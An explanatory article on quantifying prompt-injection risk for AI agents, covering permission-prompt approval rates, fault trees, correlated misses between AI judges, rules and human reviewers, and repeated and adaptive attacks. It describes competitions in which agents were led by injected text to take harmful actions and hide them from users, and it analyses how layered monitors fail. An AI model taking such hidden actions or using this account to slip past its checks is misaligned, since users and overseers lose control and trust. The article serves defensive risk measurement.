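In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Many of them may click through by reflex, but the approval rate can't establish this, because nearly all the requests are harmless and deserve approval.

Suppose two groups of users each see 10,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful. A careful group refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless prompts. A careless group approves all 10 and refuses 300 harmless prompts. Both groups have an approval rate of 97%, but the careful group's miss rate is zero and the careless group's is 100%.

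A filter can approve nearly every request and still catch most of the bad ones. OpenAI's filter, Auto-review, approved 99.1% of the real requests it received, a higher share than Claude Code's users did, yet it caught 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions. The approval rate for Claude Code's users rose from 93% in Anthropic's March report to 97% in its August report, but this doesn't show that users became less careful, because the agent may have been making fewer bad requests.

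Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. But they can reject a plan for reasons other than danger, so this figure, like the 97%, doesn't measure security.

### Sessions in which nobody asks

The approval stage may also be missing altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If *b* is the share of attacks that arrive when no check is in place, and *m* is the miss rate when the user does get asked, then

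P(attack passes approval) = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*

With *b* = 0.25 and the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, 90% of attacks pass. With the 24.2% miss rate that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt, 43% pass. Even with perfect reviewers, 25% would pass, because the reviewers would never see those attacks.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so it equals *b*, a share of attacks, only if attacks occur at the same rate in sessions with and without the checks. People may well turn the checks off for long, unattended jobs in which the agent reads more outside content, and *b* would then be higher than 25%.

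Standing permissions remove more of the checks. About half (49.5%) of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow everything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad. These may be percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users with a very broad rule could be 48% or 24%. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff had similar rules for Python.

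If such rules let a share *r* of harmful commands run without asking the user in sessions that otherwise have checks, the miss rate in those sessions becomes *r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*. If *r* were 30%, the best prompt would let through 47% of attacks in those sessions instead of 24%, and the overall figure would rise from 43% to 60%.

New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files involved automatic approval. In 31, the user was asked to approve a command, but the prompt didn't make clear what it would do to the files. Because all the reports describe cases where something went wrong, they show that missing approval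 is a practical problem, but not how much it adds to the risk per session.

Most of these figures describe Claude Code before August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. An estimate for the current product needs to average over sessions with no check, sessions with auto mode and sessions with a human reviewer. Suppose, for illustration, that these receive 20%, 60% and 20% of attacks. With the miss rates from the tester study, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.864, or 44%, of attacks pass. Nearly half of those come from the sessions with no check, so persuading people to leave the filter on would help more than improving it further.

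In auto mode, the filter decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. An analyst who has already counted the filter's miss rate in the filtering step should leave it out of the average for the approval step, because including it would count the same barrier twice.

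## Combining stages with fault trees when failures are linked

Multiplying the stage rates covers only one route into an agent. Most deployed agents have several, such as email, shared documents and web pages, and the same filter or user may guard all of them. Engineers combine such routes with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the simpler events that cause it. The arithmetic is easy if safeguards fail independently, but often they don't, and a wrong assumption about independence can distort an estimate more than a wrong rate for any single stage.

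US aerospace and missile programmes were using fault trees by the mid-1960s. The nuclear industry took up this kind of risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA.

### A tree for "private data leaves the system"

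The event at the top of the tree must be a yes-or-no outcome, with a precise definition of what happens and when. For an office assistant, this event could be that an injection makes a given user's agent send at least one private file to an outsider during one month.

The next step is to ask what directly causes that event. An injection could arrive by email, in a shared document or on a web page. Any one of these is enough, so an *OR gate* joins them. Within each channel, four things must all happen, so an *AND gate* joins those:

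- Private data leaves the system if it leaves through any of these channels (OR):
  - Email, if an injection reaches the model, the filter misses it, the agent sends the data and the user allows it (AND)
  - Shared documents, if the same four things happen there (AND)
  - Web pages, if the same four things happen there (AND)

Events that the analyst does not break down further are called *basic events*. Here, "the agent sends the data" covers both compliance and completion. Splitting it would help only if the analyst had separate numbers for the parts, or if the split showed that two branches depend on the same thing. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts make trees too deep more often than too shallow.

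Fault tree analysis also has a "no miracles" rule, under which the analyst assumes that a component works normally if its normal behaviour would help the fault along. An agent that finds files and sends emails correctly is working normally, so an analyst should be slow to count the chance that it will fail at these tasks as a safeguard.

The NASA handbook has a similarly shaped fault tree for a pipe with two valves. Water reaches the far end by accident only if it enters the pipe and both valves let it through, which calls for an AND gate. One closed valve is enough to block water that should flow, which calls for an OR gate. In the same way, an attack on an agent must get past every safeguard, but a false alarm from any one of them can stop a legitimate task.

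The probabilities below are invented. The three middle columns are shares of the injections that reach the model, each measured separately.

| Channel | An injection reaches the model during the month | The filter misses it | The agent sends the data | The user allows it | Data leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 10% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Shared documents | 2% | 20% | 15% | 50% | 0.03% |
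| Web pages | 1% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.01% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.09%, or nine leaks a month among 10,000 users. Email accounts for more than half of them. Halving the email risk would prevent 2.5 leaks a month, while blocking every web injection would prevent only one.

### Minimal cut sets and the rare-event approximation

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has three, one for each channel, with four events in each. If any of the four doesn't happen, the data doesn't leave through that channel. If some users turn off permission prompts, "the user allows it" splits into two events joined by an OR gate, "the user approves" and "the agent never asks". The tree then has six minimal cut sets, two for each channel.

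Analysts usually estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of its cut sets. This *rare-event approximation* can be too high because it counts a month twice if data leaves by two routes. In the example, the sum is 0.09% and the exact figure for independent channels is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)(1 − 0.0003)(1 − 0.0001), or 0.08998%, so the difference doesn't matter. If each channel leaked data in 40% of months, the sum would be an impossible 120%, while the true figure for independent channels would be 78%.

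The sum can never be too low, however closely the channels are linked, because it counts overlaps twice. But if the filter and the user tend to miss the same attacks, multiplying their miss rates at an AND gate gives a figure that is too low, and the error isn't visible in the tree.

### Event trees and attack-defence trees

An *event tree* goes in the opposite direction. It starts with one initiating event, such as a planted email, and branches at each stage according to whether the attack gets through. The planted-email example, with a success rate of 1.2%, is one path through such a tree. For 10,000 emails, the complete tree is:

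| Where the attack ends | Emails |
|---|---|
| Never reaches the model | 5,000 |
| Stopped by a filter | 4,000 |
| Ignored by the model | 700 |
| Started but not completed | 60 |
| Refused by the user | 120 |
| Does harm | 120 |

An event tree records partial outcomes, such as the 60 attacks that diverted the agent but caused no harm. It also handles linked stages, because each branch's probability depends on what has already happened. A fault tree is better for showing how different routes lead to the same harm. Analysts can use both by building an event tree for each channel and joining the harmful outcomes with an OR gate.

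Security analysts also draw *attack-defence trees*, in which the top event is the attacker's goal and defences attach to the steps they hinder. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, built three for a medical assistant based on a language model, including one in which the attacker's goal is to leak patients' records. They scored each step with the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating software flaws. Where no known flaw matched a step, they used the score of a similar flaw.

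Their OR gates take the highest score among the alternatives, since the attacker will choose the easiest. Their AND gates take the lowest, since the hardest step limits the attacker. In a toy example, the attacker can take control of what the model reads in two ways, which score 2.8 and 1.6, and the injection scores 2.1. The attacker uses the first way, so the whole path scores 2.1, the lower of 2.8 and 2.1.

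These scores rank attack paths, but they are not probabilities. A new safeguard that is no harder to beat than the hardest existing step leaves the path's score unchanged, even if it would stop half of all attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat human review as a change from "no user interaction" to "user interaction required", which in the standard formula lowers that step's score by 27%, whether reviewers approve 24% of harmful requests or 86%. Such a tree is useful for deciding which paths deserve attention during design, when few measurements exist, but it can't produce an end-to-end rate.

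### What independence assumes

Two safeguards are independent if the first missing an attack doesn't change the chance that the second will miss it too. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, list the assumption of independence among the limitations of fault trees because it doesn't always hold. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, advise analysts to check it for the events under each AND gate.

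If the safeguards miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation, across attacks, between whether the first safeguard missed an attack and whether the second did. It is zero if the misses are unrelated, positive if the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The first term is the usual product, and the second corrects it for this correlation.

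Even a weak correlation matters a great deal when the safeguards are good:

| Each safeguard misses | Both miss if φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 35% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% | 1% |

A φ of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate by a tenth in the first row and multiplies it by eleven in the last. The product of the individual miss rates is therefore least reliable for the safeguards with the lowest individual miss rates.

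If φ is unknown, the joint miss rate still has limits:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The upper limit holds because the pair can't miss an attack that the better safeguard catches. The lower limit is above zero only for weak safeguards. If one misses 70% of attacks and the other 60%, at least 30% of attacks must get past both. Taking the lowest score at an AND gate, as in the medical tree, resembles using the upper limit every time.

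Analysts should be careful about reusing a correlation φ from another pair of safeguards, because the largest possible φ depends on the pair's miss rates. It can reach 1 only if the two rates are equal. If one safeguard misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 50%, φ can't exceed about 0.1, and at that value the second safeguard catches none of the attacks that the first misses. With three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together.

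### Common causes and the beta factor

A single cause may disable several safeguards at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues give examples such as a design flaw in several identical parts, or a maintenance error that leaves several valves in the wrong position. Two filters on an agent might use the same underlying model, or both might cut off long pages before the paragraph with the injection. If the shared cause is known, it should have its own basic event in the tree. For example, "the filtering service is down" would be one event shared by every branch that relies on it.

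The *beta factor* is a simple way to allow for common causes that nobody has identified. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a common cause and that this cause always defeats every safeguard in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains. For two safeguards with the same miss rate *p*,

P(both miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks and β is 30%, so the common cause accounts for 3 percentage points of each filter's miss rate and separate failures for 7. About 3.5% of attacks (3% + 0.5%) then get past both filters, compared with 1% if the filters failed independently. A third filter of the same kind would lower this only to 3.03%, compared with 0.1% under independence. In the fault tree, the common cause is a cut set with a single event, so adding more filters of the same kind cannot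 lower the joint miss rate below 3%.

In one engineering example, a common cause accounts for almost all the risk. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues calculate the failure probability of a container with several seals, adapting a case from the NASA handbook. The chance that enough seals fail separately is about 3 in a trillion, but the chance that a common cause defeats the seals and a protective tape also fails is one in a million. An analyst who left out the common cause would underestimate the total failure probability by a factor of more than 300,000.

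Software failures can also be linked. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, all written separately to the same specification. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if the programmers' mistakes had been independent, because some inputs were difficult for many of the programmers.

### Two AI judges and a set of rules

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) similarly tested safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions. The test used 1,119 actions with known correct answers, and for 560 of them the correct answer was to block the action. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges and a layer of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The table compares the safeguards' joint miss rates with the products of their separate miss rates. The Opus judge was a mix of two versions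 because the provider sometimes substituted an older one.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% (43 of 560) |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% (9 of 560) |

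For Haiku and Opus, φ is about 0.43, and the second judge catches only about half of what the first misses. The rules are slightly worse than either judge alone, but pairing them with a judge works much better than pairing the two judges, because the rules miss different actions. Using a second judge from another company was not clearly better. Yang added a DeepSeek model and found that its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

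The result for the rules is promising but doesn't establish independence. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%, so the product could be too low by nearly half. The developers had also used some of the test actions to improve the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from cloud computing and similar areas, which they didn't target. Every safeguard missed most of another team's collection of risky commands, and the overlap between rules and judges on that collection was about midway between none and the maximum. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that none of them matched.

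The figures also depend on what counts as a miss. The safeguards could block an action, allow it, or send it to a person for review, and the table counts review as catching it. GPT-5.5, the fourth judge, sent 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure holds only if the reviewer always refuses harmful actions, and the evidence on permission prompts gives little support for that.

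The beta factor model fits some of these results well. A β of about 46% reproduces the 5.2% joint miss rate for Haiku and Opus and predicts about 4.9% for three similar judges, close to the 4.6% measured with Sonnet as the third. The model also predicts that a fourth judge would hardly help, but adding GPT-5.5 cut the joint misses from 26 to 5. Eight of those 21 additional catches were referrals to a person, but the other 13 are enough to show that the supposed common cause did not defeat every judge.

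Improving one safeguard's score may not improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on the stricter count that treats referrals as misses. If failures were independent, the joint miss rate would also have fallen by 20%. Yang found no improvement when the rules worked alongside any three of the judges, because those judges already caught everything important that the new rules caught.

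### Hard attacks as a rival explanation

A correlation between two safeguards' failures doesn't prove that they share a weakness. Suppose 80% of attacks are easy and two judges with no common flaw catch all of them. The other 20% are hard, and each judge independently misses half of those. Each judge then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of the total. That is five times the 1% that multiplying their miss rates would give, and close to the result for Haiku and Opus.

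The best fix depends on why the judges' failures are correlated. If both judges inherit a blind spot from the same model, replacing one of them could help. If some attacks are hard for any judge that reads the text, a different kind of safeguard is more promising. The correlation also changes with the mix of attacks. In the example, it disappears if the attacker sends only hard attacks, but the risk is then five times higher because each judge misses 50% of them and both miss 25%.

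Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how he scored difficulty and defined a miss. The data can't show which estimate is right, because the only evidence that an action is hard to catch is that other safeguards miss it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a stronger role for difficulty. They tested seven safeguards on jailbreaks, using 100 requests for harmful content. Their study doesn't cover prompt injection, but its distinctions apply there too. It separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

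| Question | What stays the same in the comparison | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard? | The request, but not the wording | Goals that are vulnerable behind both safeguards |
| Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt? | The exact text | The joint miss rate in the formula |
| How often does an attacker beat the whole system? | Nothing, since the attacker works against all the safeguards at once | The risk in use |

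Yang's study shows whether a single injection can pass more than one defence. Two papers that each tailor their attacks to a different defence can show only whether the same test cases fail against both. An analyst who finds that the same 30 test cases failed in both papers still doesn't know whether any single injection would have passed both defences.

On the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs of safeguards on their main model, leaving out pairs with the one safeguard that blocked nearly everything. Part of this correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered, rather than from shared weaknesses. When they ran the same attack twice with no safeguards, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how easy each request was removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, but only 34% on a second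 model that was harder to attack.

The second question produced an even more misleading result. Two safeguards blocked none of 800 prompts, so every attack succeeded or failed as it would have without them. Their results had a correlation of 1.0 only because neither safeguard did anything. Any study of correlated failures should include a run with no safeguard to expose this problem.

To answer the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards at once, leaving out the strongest. The attack succeeded for 57% of requests, but only 47% had succeeded against all six in separate tests. They conclude that safeguards interact in ways that separate tests can't detect. Chance may explain much of this gap. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded for 74% of requests, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. The formula then predicts that two such runs would both succeed for 0.74² + 0.62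 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67%, of requests. The overlap they found for a pair of safeguards that blocked none of the attacks was also 67%. Counting only requests that succeed in every separate run therefore makes a system look safer than it is, even if its parts don't interact.

The evidence of interaction is clearer for false alarms. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one caused a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless requests. With all seven in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so they can affect how the others behave. Overlap reduces the number of false alarms, because two safeguards that block the same harmless request cause only one refusal. If the refusals had been independent, the separate tests would have predicted 81 instead of 60.

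### A filter and a person judging the same commands

The study of 1,053 testers who each saw one dangerous command allows a similar check for a filter and a person. Anthropic reports that the filter in Claude Code caught 937 of the commands and the testers caught 143. The filter caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that the filter allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110. Anthropic did not publish this table or the comparison with independence below. Both are calculated from its counts.

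| | Person caught it | Person missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Filter missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The filter missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the 1,053 commands (0.110 × 0.864 × 1,053). Both actually missed 110, or 10.4%. Adding a person to the filter would therefore have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to only 10.4%, rather than the 9.5% expected under independence.

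The two checks' failures overlap considerably, even though their correlation is only 0.09. The filter missed 116 commands, so the pair could not have missed more than that. If the failures were independent, the pair would have missed 100, and the actual number is about 60% of the way from 100 to 116. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the filter also caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, so they were about a third as good in the cases where a second check would have helped.

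Chance alone is unlikely to explain this if the 1,053 results are separate observations. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, because one hard-to-recognise command could account for many of the joint misses. The 5.2% is also based on only six catches. Shared difficulty is a plausible cause, since a command that resembles routine ones closely enough to pass the filter may look routine to a programmer too.

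These figures are for a person and a filter that each judge every command separately, so they don't apply to a product that asks the user only about commands the filter has flagged. In such a product, a warning might make users more careful, but they would never see the 116 commands that the filter missed.

### Putting the links back into the tree

The best solution is to test linked safeguards together and treat their joint failure as one basic event, with the measured joint miss rate as its probability. In the two-judge example, the tree would have one event with a probability of 5.2% instead of two events with 10.5% each. Measuring the joint rate requires a record of which safeguards missed each attack, because the overlap can't be calculated from each safeguard's total misses.

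Measuring how often two safeguards miss the same attack also requires many tests. In one part of Yang's data, none of 129 harmful actions got past both the rules and the judges, but a true joint miss rate of 2.3% could still produce that result. To show that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get past both safeguards, a company would need to test about 3,000 attacks without a single joint miss.

When only separate rates are available, the estimate should be a range. In the tree for private data, assuming independence gave an estimate of nine leaks a month among 10,000 users. The upper limit for email is the 10% chance that an injection arrives times the smallest of the other three rates, 5%, which makes 0.5%. The same calculation gives 0.3% for documents and 0.05% for web pages. The upper limits total 0.85%, or 85 leaks a month, from the same basic rates.

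One joint measurement can narrow this range considerably. Suppose the company tests the agent only on email injections that got past the filter and finds that it tries to send the data in 20% of cases, not 5%. If the user still allows half of these attempts, the risk from email rises from 0.05% to 0.2%, and the total becomes 24 leaks a month if the other figures are right. Email contributes most to the total and its safeguards may share weaknesses, so this test is more useful than a more precise estimate for web pages.

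Failures can also be linked across users, which doesn't change the average number of leaks but does change how much the monthly number varies. If thousands of users have the same agent and filter, an injection that works on one may work on nearly all of them. Instead of roughly nine leaks every month, an average of nine could then come from many months with none and an occasional month with hundreds.

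## Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

The stage rates in a fault tree describe a single attempt, but an attacker whose first email fails can send another. Suppose each attempt against a target succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

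Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*), the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. For small *p*, the attacker reaches an even chance after roughly 0.7/*p* attempts, or about 70 when *p* is 1%.

A defence that cuts *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 0.1% prevents nine in ten successes by attackers who try once. But an attacker who makes 4,000 attempts instead of 400 still has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

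### Why an average rate misleads

The formula requires the success probability for a single target, but a benchmark usually reports an average over many. The three groups of targets in the table below all have an average *p* of 1%. The table shows the share of each group that the attacker has broken into after a given number of attempts on each target.

| Attempts per target | Every target at 1% | Targets spread evenly from 0% to 2% | Half at 0%, half at 2% |
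|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 90 | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| 400 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

In the last column, the attacker breaks nearly all the weak targets within 400 attempts and never breaks the others, so the curve levels off at 50%. Whenever success rates differ between targets, using the average rate in the formula overestimates the success of repeated attempts.

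The average still gives the right estimate for a campaign that tries each person once. An attacker who sends one email to each of 400 people can expect four victims in any of the three groups. If the attacker instead sends all 400 emails to one person, the result depends on which kind of target that person is.

Real tests show the same flattening. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strong attacks broke through Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for 100, which is far too high.

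A defence can also look much better per attempt than per target. In the coding test in Anthropic's September card, turning on the probes that detect injections cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%. The number of scenarios, out of 40, that the attacker broke at least once in 200 attempts fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18.

When attempts are few and the success rate is very low, these differences hardly matter. On the Gray Swan benchmark built from competition attacks, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. The formula predicts 1.05% for 15 attempts, and the reported figure is 1.0%.

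### The power law in averaged success

In the middle column of the table, 12.5% of targets are still unbroken after 400 attempts and 1.25% after 4,000, so the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to cut the remainder to a tenth. Researchers first noticed this pattern in real data. If every target had a *p* of 1%, the same tenfold increase would leave practically none unbroken.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Earlier studies had found that when a model gets *k* attempts at each of many tasks, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, *ak*⁻ᵇ. When success is common, this quantity is close to the share of tasks still unbroken. But for any single task, the chance that it is still unbroken should fall exponentially, by a constant factor with each attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues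 confirmed this with jailbreaks of several models on 159 harmful prompts and attempts by smaller models at 128 mathematics problems.

Both patterns can hold at once if enough tasks have a success probability close to zero. The easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, and after that the average depends on the hard ones. The exponent *b* depends on how densely the success probabilities cluster near zero. An even spread, as in the middle column, gives a *b* of 1, and a heavier concentration near zero gives a smaller *b* and slower progress for the attacker. Llama 3 8B was the one model in the data with no such hard cases. Every prompt eventually worked against it, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

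A team can therefore forecast the effect of many attempts from a smaller test if it estimates the whole distribution of *p*. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a few attempts at each harmful query, fits a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1) to the results, and uses it to predict success with more attempts. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a similar method estimated *b* with about a tenth of the error produced by fitting a line to the averages.

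The forecast is least reliable when it extends far beyond the number of attempts in the test, because it then relies on the assumed shape of the curve near zero. A target with a *p* of 0.1% will almost certainly be broken within 4,000 attempts, but it will survive 50 test attempts 95% of the time, so in the test it usually looks the same as a target that nobody can break.

Two systems with the same one-attempt success rate can also have very different success rates after repeated attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) tested 100 malicious prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The average one-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, the success probabilities of individual prompts spread over many more values, which left more room for repeated attempts to raise the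 success rate.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition in which motivated attackers targeted AI agents. Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes, offering $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

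Each scenario gave the participant one place to put text, such as the body of a marketing email, and one harmful action to aim for. In one, the participant had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply concealed that action.

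The headline rates are lower than the rates of harm because they count only harmful actions that the agent also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action in 23.7% of such cases, which, combined with its headline rate, implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The concealed rate is more useful for actions that the user can undo after noticing them, but the overall rate of harmful action is a better starting point for payments that can't be recalled. That overall rate might have been higher if the participants had aimed only for harm.

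Participants broke even the stronger models through repeated attempts, despite low success rates per attempt. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If its 0.5% success rate per attempt had been the same in every scenario, and the attempts had been spread evenly, they would have broken it in about 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario they faced.

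### What the competition says about ordinary attackers

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant has almost none of the advantages the participants had. The participants could see the conversation up to the injection, knew exactly which action to trigger, and could read the agent's response and try again. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their filters, and the injected text always reached the model.

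Calling the 3.2% success rate an "upper bound" is too strong, because it counts every rough draft as an attempt. Participants could try a text, look at the result and submit it for judging only if it seemed to work. Of the 67,634 texts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. A criminal with an account for the same product can also draft in private and launch only the finished attack.

When Dziemian and colleagues repeated a sample of successful attacks on the same model, the attacks worked again at least half the time for the Claude and GPT families. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker might therefore need hundreds of private attempts to find an attack that works on a strong model, but could then launch it with a success rate closer to 50% than to 0.5%, at least where no filter blocks it.

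Participants' skill also varied widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes to the text. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families each came from a single participant. Most ordinary attackers could copy such an attack once somebody published it, even though they could not invent one themselves.

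The competition rate is therefore probably too high for an untested email from a stranger and too low for a finished attack. Its best use is to compare models, since most of them faced similar numbers of participants. An estimate of risk should instead use how much effort competitors needed to find a working attack and how often that attack works once found.

### Scoring errors accumulate too

Every attempt also gives the scorer another chance to be wrong. If a scorer wrongly marks a share *f* of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. This is the same formula as for an attacker's chance of at least one success, with *f* in place of *p*. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if *f* is 1% and a test allows 50 attempts per goal, the scorer would mark about 39.5% of goals as broken even if no attack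 had worked. With 400 attempts, it would mark about 98%.

Missed successes distort a test of repeated attempts much less than false positives do. Suppose *p* is 1% and the scorer misses 30% of the successes. The effective rate is then 0.7%, and the measured chance of at least one success in 400 attempts is 94% instead of 98%. Because one detected success is enough to count the attack as successful, the scorer needs a very low false positive rate, even if that means missing some real successes.

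In their own experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small older model, 100 times each without changing a word. They counted a request as successful if any of its 100 answers passed. With one answer per request, all three of their scoring methods had given a success rate of 0%.

| How the answers were scored | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
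| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model that checks for a specific, convincing answer | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

Some incoherent answers passed the first check because they contained no refusal. The rise from zero to somewhere near 40% or 50% is probably real, although it depends on one reader's judgement of the answers. The rest of the apparent risk came from the scoring.

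These were jailbreaks, where a scorer has to judge text. For an agent, a program can often check whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money was transferred, which leaves less room for error. Where a language model does the judging, checking by hand takes less work than it sounds, because a team needs to confirm only one success per scenario. A test with 40 scenarios and 8,000 attempts might need as few as 40 checks.

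### Attack rates are not constants

So far, *p* has stayed the same on every attempt. It rises when the attacker changes the attack after each failure. Chen and colleagues measured this with injections from their collection of web pages. An automated attacker tried each injection on a browser agent in a closed test environment. After each failure, it used the agent's behaviour to rewrite the injection and tried again, up to 64 times. The original injections had succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the rewritten ones succeeded in 30.66% to 95.41%, with an average of 78.79%.

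Some of that increase may come from the extra tries. For 64 independent attempts, the formula turns 0.49% into 27% and 4.00% into 93%, close to the measured range. But repeated attempts with the same text on the same page are far from independent, so unchanged retries would probably raise the rate much less. A fair comparison gives the original and adapted attacks the same number of tries, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. In their tests, one jailbreak method led another by 64% to 32% under the original settings. When they allowed each method up to five answers, the first method trailed by 16% to 66%, though this change also gave it fewer separate searches.

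Published defences have the same weakness as published attack rates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 of them with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

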